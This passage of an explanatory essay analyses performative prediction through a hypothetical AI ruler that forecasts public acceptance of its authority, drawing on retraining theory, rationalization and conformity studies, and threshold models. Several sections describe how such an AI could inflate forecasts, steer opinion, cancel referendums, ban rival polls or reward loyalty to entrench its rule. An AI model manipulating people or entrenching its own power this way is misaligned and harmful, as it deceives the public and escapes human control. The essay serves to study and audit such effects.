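Separate forecasts can also drive apart groups that began with the same opinions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses retraining when the strength of feedback varies with people's characteristics. Suppose that without a forecast, 30 percent of people in both the north and the south would accept the AI's authority, and that each region reacts only to its own forecast. Each forecast point adds half a point to acceptance in the north and subtracts half a point in the south. Yearly retraining then moves acceptance toward 60 percent in the north and 20 percent in the south. Someone who saw only the later figures might conclude that the two regions had always disagreed about the AI.

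### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population moves for each unit of change in the parameters. The movement is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In the 30-to-60 example, raising the forecast by 10 points moves 5 percent of people from 0 (refusing) to 1 (accepting). That is a distance of 0.05 for a change of 0.10, so ε is 0.5.

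The other two symbols describe the loss function. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity constant, γ, is the loss's minimum upward curvature, so a large γ means a sharply defined minimum. For the squared loss on a single forecast, both are 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which the example meets.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof that compares two models, θ and φ, after each is retrained on the population it produced. The distance between the original models is *d*, and the retrained models are *G*(θ) and *G*(φ).

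1. The populations D(θ) and D(φ) are at most ε*d* apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At *G*(φ), the average loss on D(φ) has zero slope, because *G*(φ) minimises it. Replacing D(φ) with D(θ) changes the slope by at most β times the distance between the populations, so the slope there is now at most εβ*d*.
3. Since the loss curves upwards by at least γ, a point with a slope that small is at most εβ*d*/γ from the minimum on D(θ), which is *G*(θ).

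Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it. In the example the factor is 0.5, which is why the gap to 60 percent halved each year. Starting 30 points away, the AI gets within one point after five rounds. An AI that started with an inflated forecast of 95 percent would also converge to 60.

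This condition is stricter than the continuity that the 1954 theorem required, but it also gives the forecaster a way to reach the fixed point. The country with true forecasts at 10, 60 and 90 percent fails the condition because its response function has a maximum slope of about 1.25, which makes ε greater than one.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail when any one of the three conditions on sensitivity, smoothness and convexity doesn't hold. In their example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, retraining alternates forever between the two most extreme models, however weakly the model affects the population.

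### Two ways to predict well

Suppose the AI has published a forecast that 30 percent of people will accept its authority, and 45 percent now do. On the current data, a forecast of 60 percent has a squared error of (0.60 − 0.45)² = 0.0225, but if the AI publishes it, 60 percent accept and the error is zero. A forecast of 45 percent fits the current data perfectly, but publishing it raises acceptance to 52.5 percent and leaves an error of about 0.0056.

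Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ when the current model is φ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the population as it is now, and reducing it is learning. The term in brackets is the change in that loss when deployment moves the population, and reducing it is steering. The equation is true by definition, since the first and last terms cancel, but it shows that a forecaster can lower its loss in two different ways. The table applies the equation to three forecasts, using squared loss averaged over individuals.

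| New forecast | Loss on the current population | Change after publication | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2475 | +0.0075 | 0.2550 |
| 60% | 0.2700 | −0.0300 | 0.2400 |
| 100% | 0.5500 | −0.3500 | 0.2000 |

The forecast that fits people worst today scores best after publication. How much an AI could gain from publishing such a forecast depends on its performative power, and whether it would try depends on its incentives.

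Retraining uses only the second column, so it picks 45 percent. In this sense the AI is only learning. Yet publishing 45 percent still raises acceptance by 7.5 points, and repeating the process raises it to 60 percent. An AI could therefore sincerely say that it has never tried to steer anyone and still have produced half of the acceptance it reports.

Retraining may also be a poor way to minimise performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how much the loss can change with the data. In this example *L* is 1, so the stable and optimal forecasts can be at most 50 points apart. The actual gap is 40 points, so the guarantee holds but is not very reassuring. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) addresses such gaps with methods that minimise performative risk directly. These methods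 are a natural improvement for a company that wants accurate predictions, but a ruler that used them would be replacing accidental influence over people's acceptance with calculated influence.

### Accurate surveys in an echo chamber

Once the AI's forecast of consent reaches 60 percent, its surveys find 60 percent every year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it. An auditor can check whether the model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether the new version predicts those data better. But current data don't show how people would respond to a different forecast.

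In another country, 60 percent might accept the AI's rule whatever it published. Its surveys would look just like the later ones from the country where baseline acceptance is 30 percent. The two countries could be distinguished using the earlier surveys, which found 30, 45 and 52.5 percent, but an AI that retrains only on the latest data doesn't use them and might delete them as out of date.

Hardt shows that when outcomes depend linearly on the forecast, two rounds of retraining are enough to recover the strength of the feedback and the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast. Here, raising the forecast from 30 to 45 percent raised acceptance from 45 to 52.5 percent, so the feedback strength is 7.5/15 = 0.5. Subtracting half of the first forecast from the acceptance that followed it gives 45 − 15 = 30 percent, which is the acceptance that doesn't depend on the forecast. An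 auditor who had kept the old surveys could therefore estimate that half of the final 60 percent was due to the forecasts.

The calculation extrapolates to a forecast of zero, so it gives baseline acceptance only if publishing "0 percent" has the same effect as publishing nothing. The example assumes this, but in a real country publishing "0 percent" might cause an uproar. The method also fails if opinion changes for other reasons, as Hardt points out. Suppose a bad harvest lowers baseline acceptance from 30 to 27 percent just before the last of the three surveys, which then finds 49.5 percent instead of 52.5. The auditor would calculate a feedback strength of 0.3 and a baseline of 36 percent, which is higher than the true baseline before or after the harvest. Populations usually do drift in this way, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the definitions of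 stability and optimality to models that have to track both this drift and the effects of their own predictions.

Hardt also finds that adding a penalty for large predictions can make retraining converge, however strong the positive feedback. The penalty works by making the forecasts deliberately too low. In the 30-to-60 country, a penalty of half the squared forecast would make the AI publish a forecast of 30 percent every year, while 45 percent accepted its authority. The forecast would match baseline acceptance, even though publishing it had persuaded another 15 percent of the country to accept.

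An echo chamber can be worse if the AI hears from only some of the population. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that using only observed outcomes can distort retraining and undermine its guarantee of convergence. Even when retraining converges, the result may be wrong. If people who reject the AI's rule are half as likely to answer its survey, and the AI doesn't correct for this, its forecasts in the same country settle at about 84 percent, while actual acceptance is about 72 percent. Every year about 84 percent of respondents accept the rule, so the survey seems to confirm the forecast.

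### Weaker assumptions and finite samples

What people accept may well be highly sensitive to a ruler's forecasts, and it can change abruptly at a threshold because officials often act on thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff may get extra help. Two almost identical pupils on either side of the cutoff can therefore have quite different prospects. An AI that sent mediators to every district with predicted acceptance below 40 percent would create the same kind of jump.

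Farina and Perdomo prove that a forecaster can reach a form of stability without any assumption about how people respond. The result applies to "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the forecaster picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, this mixture is stable, because no single model would have done better on the data the mixture generates.

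This is a weaker achievement than it sounds, because the forecasts can become stable while acceptance does not. Imagine a country in which everyone accepts the AI's rule after a forecast of 50 percent or less, and nobody does after a higher one. Ordinary retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 100 percent and is always completely wrong. If the AI instead starts with a forecast of 50 percent and then publishes the average of all its past surveys, its later forecasts are 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50, 57 and so on, approaching 50. Over many years, no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better. But acceptance still swings between everyone and no one, so almost every forecast misses by about 50 points.

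Finding a single stable model is much harder once feedback is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the threshold ε = γ/β, the problem becomes as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the population responds linearly. But the difficulty comes from having many parameters. An AI that publishes one national figure could find a fixed point of a continuous response function by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, though each halving would require a new announcement and another survey.

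The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues describes other results that relax the original assumptions. Some assume that people respond to a model's predictions instead of its exact parameters, which is more realistic because few people would ever see the parameters. One such approach also makes the convexity condition much easier to satisfy for neural networks. For losses that aren't convex, researchers have proved convergence only to models that are approximately stable, meaning that small adjustments would improve them little.

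The original theorem also assumes that the forecaster observes the whole population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasters that see only a sample, and finds a trade-off between changing people and learning about them. It illustrates this with records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 had changed in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. For a model retrained on the changed data, the bound on how much worse it could do in the wider population was about 0.30 in logistic loss. The changes accounted for 0.29 of this and ordinary sampling error for 0.01. This bound is a worst case, and the actual error could be far smaller. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a 50 percent chance would have a total loss of about 0.69.

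In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues consider, people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. An AI might test its forecasts in a loyal province, where people come to agree with whatever it announces, and then publish them across a country where most people resent being told what they think. Sampling more people from the loyal province would not reveal the problem.

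### Attitudes that outlast a forecast

In the basic distribution map, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. If the AI stopped forecasting after ten years at 60 percent, acceptance in the example would immediately return to 30 percent. Political attitudes seem unlikely to work like this. Someone who has spent ten years defending the AI to her family probably won't change her mind because it stopped announcing forecasts.

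*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the new population depends on both the model and the previous population. In one of its examples, only part of the population responds in each round. If half the people in the 30-to-60 country reconsider their view each year, retraining still leads to 60 percent acceptance, but takes twelve years instead of five to get within one point of it. When the forecasts stop, acceptance falls gradually, to 45 percent after one year and 37.5 percent after two.

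Memory can also make retraining unstable. Brown and colleagues give an example with squared loss in which the outcome depends equally on the last forecast and the last outcome. Because retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, the two influences add up. Retraining therefore converges only if each influence is below 0.5, whereas without memory the forecast's influence would only need to be below 1.

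The convergence results require that if the forecaster kept using the same model, the population would eventually settle at a level that didn't depend on its history. This may not hold for acceptance. Suppose that people in the 30-to-60 country never go back to rejecting the AI's rule once they have accepted it, perhaps because they have given up their old land titles. In its first year, the AI publishes an inflated forecast of 90 percent, and 75 percent accept. From then on it publishes the latest survey result. A forecast of 75 percent would persuade only 67.5 percent of a population in which nobody had accepted before, but here nobody changes back, so acceptance stays at 75 percent and every later forecast is correct. Any level from 60 to 80 percent could persist in this way, depending on the highest forecast the AI had made.

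We have little direct evidence about which kind of memory a real population would have. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, since collecting one would mean deploying many models and waiting to see how people responded to each. Most experiments in the field instead add an invented response to existing data. Many of the more tractable results assume that each person reacts only to the prediction about them. That is plausible for a pupil who gets extra tutoring, but much less so for acceptance of a government, where people may care more about what the AI predicts for everyone else.

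## How hearing a forecast changes what people accept

In the hypothetical examples so far, each extra point in the AI's forecast typically changed acceptance by half a point or more. Experiments on how people react to news about the future, and about each other, suggest that a single announcement usually has a smaller effect and sometimes the opposite one. No experiment has tested a ruling AI's forecast of acceptance, so the evidence comes from studies of speed limits, tuition fees, opinion polls and games played for a few dollars.

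Someone who hears a forecast that 70 percent of people will accept the AI's rule might go along with it for several reasons. She might conclude that the AI will stay in power and come to terms with that, or suspect that it already knows what she will do. She might take the majority's opinion as a guide to her own. Or she might still object but see no point in protesting alone. These reasons depend on different features of the forecast, and most can also turn people against the AI.

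### Making peace with the inevitable

People tend to think better of an outcome when they expect it. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes a survey of 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each survey began with a forecast from a supposed panel of experts, ranging from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. Republicans and Democrats both rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when the forecast favoured him, even if he belonged to the other party, although the rise in Democrats' ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People with no party preference showed no clear change.

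A predicted vote share also shows how many people support each candidate, so this study can't separate the effects of expectation and conformity. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a forecast that didn't show what other students wanted. The researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a large or small change in tuition fees. The more likely a large increase seemed, the less students objected to it, and the less likely a large cut seemed, the less keen they were on it. The probability made no difference to their views of small changes. Students still preferred cuts to increases, so expecting an increase only reduced their dislike of it. A forecast might similarly leave a furious opponent of the AI's rule resigned to it, and a survey might count that resignation as acceptance.

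Certainty seems to matter as well as likelihood. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 undergraduates that lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would lower them if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Students told the change was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did, a reaction psychologists call rationalization. Students told it was only likely viewed it less favourably than the control group did, which psychologists call reactance. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

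The second experiment, with 258 US residents, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Compared with the control group, people who read that the ban was certain attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel, and people who read that there was a small chance officials would reject it attached more. Neither effect appeared when the ban would apply in India. This counts against the idea that participants simply took the ban's certainty as a sign that it was good policy, since they could have drawn the same conclusion about India.

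These results may be compatible with the tuition study, in which students minded an increase with an 80 percent chance less than one with a 20 percent chance, even though both were uncertain. Kay and colleagues had no group that heard nothing about tuition, so all of their students may have reacted against the increase, but less strongly when it seemed likely. However, Laurin and colleagues found no such difference between people who thought the ban very likely and people who thought it somewhat likely. It is unclear whether reactance fades as an outcome becomes more probable or disappears only when the outcome is certain.

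People can't learn from a forecast that 70 percent will accept the AI whether its rule is certain to last. Where nobody can remove the AI, they may take the figure as confirmation that nothing will change. If the constitution requires a referendum in two years, the same figure implies a comfortable win for the AI, but hearing it also reminds people that they could still vote the AI out. On this evidence, the forecast would be more likely to increase acceptance in the country where people have less power to refuse. Laurin and colleagues offer a similar explanation of the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East. Citizens may rationalize a regime that feels permanent, then turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. The researchers also doubt that people would rationalize a restriction as sudden and abhorrent as state-arranged marriage.

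The wording of the announcement could matter too. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted against a restrictive policy only when the researchers drew their full attention to the restriction. Otherwise they tended to endorse the policy. Announcing that "seventy percent will accept losing the right to appeal" might therefore provoke resistance that "seventy percent will accept the new arrangements" would not.

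### Rationalizing, learning and adjusting

Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) looked for the same tendency outside the laboratory by comparing attitudes just before and just after three changes took effect (sample sizes are from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*). In San Francisco, 50 residents surveyed after a ban on plastic water bottles were more favourable to it than 29 surveyed before. In Ontario, 121 smokers who answered a second survey after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios lowered their estimates of how much they had previously smoked there, while another 127 who answered it just before the ban did not. The largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. In the three days afterwards, nearly twice as many had become more positive about him as had become more negative.

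The San Francisco sample is too small to support much on its own, and it compared different people. The inauguration study is stronger because Laurin registered its design and analysis in advance and questioned the same people each time. But in all three cases attitudes changed after the event, beyond any effect of expecting it. This makes baseline acceptance harder to measure. Suppose 45 percent of people say they would accept an AI government the week before it takes power, and 55 percent accept it the week after, with no forecast. If the AI had published a forecast of 55 percent in between, it would seem to have persuaded a tenth of the country, when it had only predicted a change that would have happened anyway. Laurin draws a similar conclusion in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, that polls about a coming policy overestimate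 the opposition that will emerge.

People may also come to accept a policy because they find that it works. Before Stockholm tried a congestion charge in 2006, most residents opposed it. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth during the seven-month trial, and a narrow majority then voted to keep the charge. Drivers had time to notice the emptier roads, so their change of mind need not have been rationalization. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* applies Laurin's research to New York and predicts that motorists will come to view the charge there more favourably, however it affects their commute. The Stockholm trial suggests that the effect on their commute may matter too.

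Learning is a less convincing explanation of Laurin's results. Few people could have discovered the benefits of a smoking ban in two days, and attitudes to Trump improved even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and disapproved of his performance at the inauguration. A ruling AI can't dismiss learning so easily, because its survey comes two years after its forecast. By then people will know whether the hospitals run better, and a rise in acceptance from 55 to 70 percent might have nothing to do with the announcement.

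Kay and colleagues drew partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which has also done badly in a large test. The theory holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. In a standard experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The theory predicts that they will change their minds more if they felt free to refuse, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses an attempt by 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants, to reproduce this effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that most of the students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, and that those who had a choice changed their attitudes no more than those who had none.

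The replication tested neither forecasts nor restrictions, so it does not refute the findings on inevitability. Sleegers and colleagues don't think it refutes dissonance theory either, and critics have pointed out that even the students without a choice reported feeling moderately free. The difference in sample size is more worrying. The replication's main analysis had over 1,200 people per group, while nearly all the earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list had fewer than 35. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons had about 25 per group in their first experiment and 32 in their second. The negative reaction they reported to a speed limit that was only likely fell just short of significance in the full sample. Their finding about certainty is plausible, but it needs a test about as large as the replication.

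The replication did find that students who wrote in favour of higher fees were less opposed to them afterwards than students who wrote about something else, whether or not they had a choice about what to write. If the AI made every permit applicant write a paragraph on the benefits of its rule, some might come to believe what they wrote, but the cause would be the writing, not a forecast.

### Believing that the AI already knows

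A prediction can also influence people who think the forecaster can predict their choices. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied this with 1,305 participants and a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. The participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contains one dollar. Box B contains three dollars if an AI has predicted that she will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The AI has already made its prediction, so her choice can't change the contents, and she always gets a dollar more by taking both. But if she thinks the AI can predict her choice, she may reason that leaving the dollar would be a sign that Box B contains the three dollars.

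In the first study, 41 percent of people left the dollar when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second study, 42 to 45 percent left it with an AI and 15 percent with a random generator. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar by 3.39. The share of people who left it increased by a smaller factor, rising by more than half in the first study and nearly tripling in the second.

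The AI made no real predictions in these studies, and the researchers told participants nothing about its accuracy. In the second study, participants still guessed that it would be right about 62 percent of the time. Those who left the dollar and those who took it gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't have been enough by itself to make people leave the dollar. People seem to grant this authority to human experts too. In hypothetical scenarios about job interviews, data plans and freelance work, 27 percent of choices followed the same pattern after an AI prediction and 37 percent after a human expert's, compared with 11 percent when there was no prediction.

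Suppose the AI announces that it has already allocated new flats to the people it expects to accept its rule. A tenant who opposes the AI can't change the allocation by changing his mind, but he might still register his support, hoping he is the kind of person who got a flat. The AI has not threatened him, and its predictions needn't be accurate. But the effect depends on a prediction about him personally and a reward tied to it. A forecast that 70 percent of the country will accept the AI's rule provides neither, so he can believe it and still count himself among the other 30 percent.

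When they chose, the participants also did not know what the AI had predicted. The experiments therefore show the effect of believing that a prediction exists, not of hearing it. Some participants left the dollar because they expected the AI to predict that they would make the safer choice, and they wanted to do the opposite. If the AI had published its predictions in advance, these participants might have defied them.

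In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them it always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half that they would take both. The overall accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that observers might conclude the AI was good at predicting people.

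The warning is sound, but the payoffs are a simpler explanation for the rise in accuracy. Accuracy rose only in the group for which the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. Box B was then always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had an obvious reason to take the dollar next time. In the other group, Box B always held three dollars, and repeatedly predicting that people would leave the dollar did not make more of them leave it. People adapted to the rewards that the predictions set, so the result is better evidence about forecasters who act on their forecasts than about the effect of hearing a forecast.

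In the last round, though, 31 percent of the group with the empty boxes still took Box B alone, about twice the share who did so with the random generator in the second study. The two figures come from different experiments, and the people with the random generator chose only once, but the difference suggests that some people keep deferring to a predictor that has been wrong about them every time.

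### Following the majority

Opinion polls resemble the AI's announcement more closely, since both give the share of people who hold a view. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. They then showed each person a randomly chosen figure for national support, between 20 and 80 percent, and asked again. Raising the figure from 20 to 80 percent increased the average likelihood of voting for the policy by 8.1 points. The increase was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections. Only the free trade result was statistically significant on its own.

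These numbers give a rough idea of how steep a real response function might be. An increase of 8.1 points for a 60-point change in the figure is a slope of 0.135. Suppose that 55 percent of people would accept the AI's rule without a forecast, and that they currently believe only 40 percent do. If a forecast works by changing that belief,

*R*(*p*) = 0.55 + 0.135(*p* − 0.40).

The only forecast that would come true is about 57 percent. If the AI published 70 percent, only 59 percent would accept. With the steeper slope for free trade, 0.225, the forecast that would come true is about 59 percent, and a forecast of 70 percent would produce 62 percent acceptance. Conformity this strong would therefore move acceptance by only a few points, and in each case only one forecast would come true.

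The effect varied widely between people. Rothschild and Malhotra's estimates imply that raising the reported level of support from 20 to 80 percent increased support by about 19 points among people who were exactly undecided, and by almost nothing among those who were already certain. They suggest that free trade showed the largest effect because many people had no firm opinion on it, did not know what others thought and could not rely on a political party's position. People might be in a similar position on rule by an AI in its first year. If parties later took sides on it, the same forecast would probably change fewer people's opinions.

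The experiment also measured opinions immediately after people had seen one figure. A government could repeat its figure every week for years, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up or wear off. A more important limitation for the choice between publishing and staying silent is that every respondent saw some figure, so the main comparison is between high and low support. If low figures put people off but high figures attract nobody, a forecast of 70 percent would do no more for the AI than silence. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* suggests otherwise, because in its survey experiment on political parties, news that a party was gaining had a stronger effect than news that it was losing.

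*Do Polls Influence Opinions* (2017), the experiment closest to the AI's yearly retraining, showed respondents the answers that earlier respondents had given to questions about Syrian refugees and compulsory measles vaccination. If people follow the majority strongly enough, an early lead should keep growing, but the researchers found no such feedback loop. We would expect this with a slope of 0.135, because a ten-point difference between two initial forecasts would shrink to 1.4 points after one round and 0.2 after the next.

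### Resisting only if others will

A farmer who is alone in refusing to register his land with the AI may lose the land. If half the district refuses, the AI may have to negotiate. His decision therefore depends on how many others he expects to refuse, even if his opinion of the AI stays the same.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of behaviour in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the share of people who must take part before that person will. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the population with a threshold of *x* or less. If people believe a forecast that a share *p* will accept the AI's rule, they expect the remaining 1 − *p* to resist. Everyone with a threshold at or below that level then resists, and the rest accept, so

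*R*(*p*) = 1 − *F*(1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, 10 will resist whatever the others do. Another 20 will resist if they expect at least 20 percent of the village to do so, and 30 more will if they expect at least 40 percent to. The remaining 40 will never resist.

| Published forecast of acceptance | Resistance people expect | People who resist | Acceptance that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
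| 90% | 10% | 10 | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 30 | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 30 | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 60 | 40% |

Forecasts of 90, 70 and 40 percent compliance would all come true. If the AI publishes the 90 percent forecast, it will record 90 of the 100 villagers complying, although 60 would resist if they expected enough others to join them. Conformity changes what people think of the AI, whereas here the villagers change only what they do. An anonymous survey might reveal whether opinions have changed, but it might not if people suspect the AI of reading their answers.

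A true forecast can also reduce acceptance. Suppose that before the AI publishes anything, everyone in the village expects only 5 percent to resist, and 10 people do, so baseline acceptance is 90 percent. The AI then forecasts 70 percent acceptance, which implies that 30 percent will resist. Another 20 people are willing to resist if they expect at least 20 percent of the village to do so. They stop complying, and acceptance falls to 70 percent. The forecast is self-fulfilling because isolated opponents learn from it how many others will resist.

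An AI would find it hard to know these thresholds in advance. Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins. The first person starts a riot, the second joins because one person is rioting, and eventually everyone takes part. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person. The two crowds would look almost identical in an opinion survey, and people may not know their own thresholds until they have to decide whether to join.

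A forecast can coordinate people only if they expect others to have heard it and to take it seriously. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) makes this argument about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as public probabilities. Many people may privately suspect that a candidate cannot win, but a widely quoted price lets each of them assume that the others have seen the same number. Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when the signal is public, credible and lasting, and has no rival. During the 2024 US election, different markets often gave different odds, which would have made it harder to coordinate around any of them. If an AI published the country's only forecast, people would have no conflicting odds to choose between.

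Accuracy seems to matter less than prominence in whether people act on a forecast. According to figures that Nechepurenko cites, the most prominent market, Polymarket, did better than chance in 67 percent of its 2024 election markets, compared with 93 percent for the much smaller PredictIt. Everyone could similarly start planning around the AI's forecast before it has any record of being right. But Nechepurenko's argument is mainly conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how much market prices changed anyone's behaviour. Nechepurenko also expects donors, journalists and party officials to respond far more than ordinary voters.

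### When a forecast rallies opponents

A forecast of widespread acceptance can make the AI's supporters complacent and alarm its opponents. Nechepurenko mentions two favourites that lost in 2016. Betting markets gave Remain a chance of about 75 percent on the day of the Brexit referendum, and October forecasts gave Hillary Clinton 84 to 90 percent in the US election. These cases don't show that the forecasts caused the results, because an event with a one-in-four chance happens fairly often anyway. Nechepurenko accepts that nobody can tell in advance which way a prominent forecast will move people, and suggests that it depends on how partisan they are, how many have already mobilised and how the media report the number.

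The experimental evidence on complacency is mixed. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes argue in *Projecting Confidence* that forecasts expressed as a chance of winning confuse the public and discourage people from voting. A Towards Data Science article on this research, also titled *Projecting Confidence*, adds that such forecasts affect the leading candidate more. But in laboratory elections run by Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2012), people were more willing to pay the cost of voting when they expected their side to be further ahead. Complacency would matter more in a referendum than in a survey, since ticking "willing" on a questionnaire takes little effort.

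Alarm could do more damage in the village. Suppose that 15 of the 40 people who would otherwise never resist dislike the idea of a ruler with almost no opposition, and will start resisting if the AI forecasts more than 85 percent acceptance. If the AI publishes a forecast of 90 percent, these 15 join the ten who always resist, so 25 people resist instead of the predicted ten. The 20 people with a threshold of 20 percent then join them, bringing the total to 45, and so do the 30 with a threshold of 40 percent. Resistance reaches 75 percent, and acceptance falls to 25 percent. If the AI had forecast 70 percent instead, nobody would have been alarmed and the forecast would have come true.

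### Persuading people without being right

A forecast can increase acceptance and still be wrong. In the example above, a forecast of 70 percent with the average effect that Rothschild and Malhotra found raised acceptance from 55 to 59 percent, so it was still 11 points too high.

This is a particular problem if the forecast works by making the AI's rule seem permanent, because that impression may depend little on the exact figure. If any confident announcement added six points to a baseline of 55 percent, a forecast of 61 percent would come true but a forecast of 70 percent would not. Coordination can support much larger changes, because people use the figure to judge how much resistance to expect. The table lists the conditions that the evidence and the threshold model suggest for a forecast of high acceptance.

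| How the forecast works | When it could be self-fulfilling | When it could be self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's rule seems inevitable | People see no way to remove the AI, and the forecast allows for their adjustment | People see a chance of removing it and are paying attention to what they have lost |
| The AI seems to know what each person will do | It makes personal predictions, and people expect a reward for being predictable | People know its prediction and want to prove it wrong |
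| Others seem to approve | Many people are undecided, and the forecast is only slightly above baseline acceptance | Many people prefer to go against the majority |
| Others seem unlikely to resist | Everyone hears the same credible figure, and it matches the spread of thresholds | The figure alarms opponents, or supporters stay at home |

The same announcement can have several of these effects at once. A clerk may resign herself to the AI while a lawyer who uses the appeals office every week becomes angrier, and a survey of both might show no average change. The effects also depend heavily on conditions that a ruler can change. An AI could cancel the referendum that gives people hope of removing it, ban rival polls or reserve flats for people it expects to be loyal. The accuracy of its forecast would then depend more on these actions and less on how people reacted to hearing it.

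## How acting on a forecast makes it come true

A ruler who keeps a forecast secret can still make it come true by making plans that assume it, just as doctors who expect a patient to die can cause the death by withdrawing treatment. Mertens argues in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) that a prediction has no effect until someone uses it, and that telling people about it is only one way to use it.

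An AI that expects people to accept its rule can act on that forecast in several ways. It can remove opportunities to refuse, for example by closing the office that handles requests to leave the country. It can spend money to reward acceptance. It can also shape what people see and want so that fewer wish to refuse.

### How withholding treatment can improve a model's score

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem formally, using the example of a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the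 hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients whom the treatment was helping.

The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 60% | 40% |
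| Survivors if the hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 |
| Survivors if the hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 |

Hospitals often judge such models by discrimination, meaning how well they separate patients who survive from those who die. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, twenty more people die after the hospital adopts the model, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and the model passes its validation.

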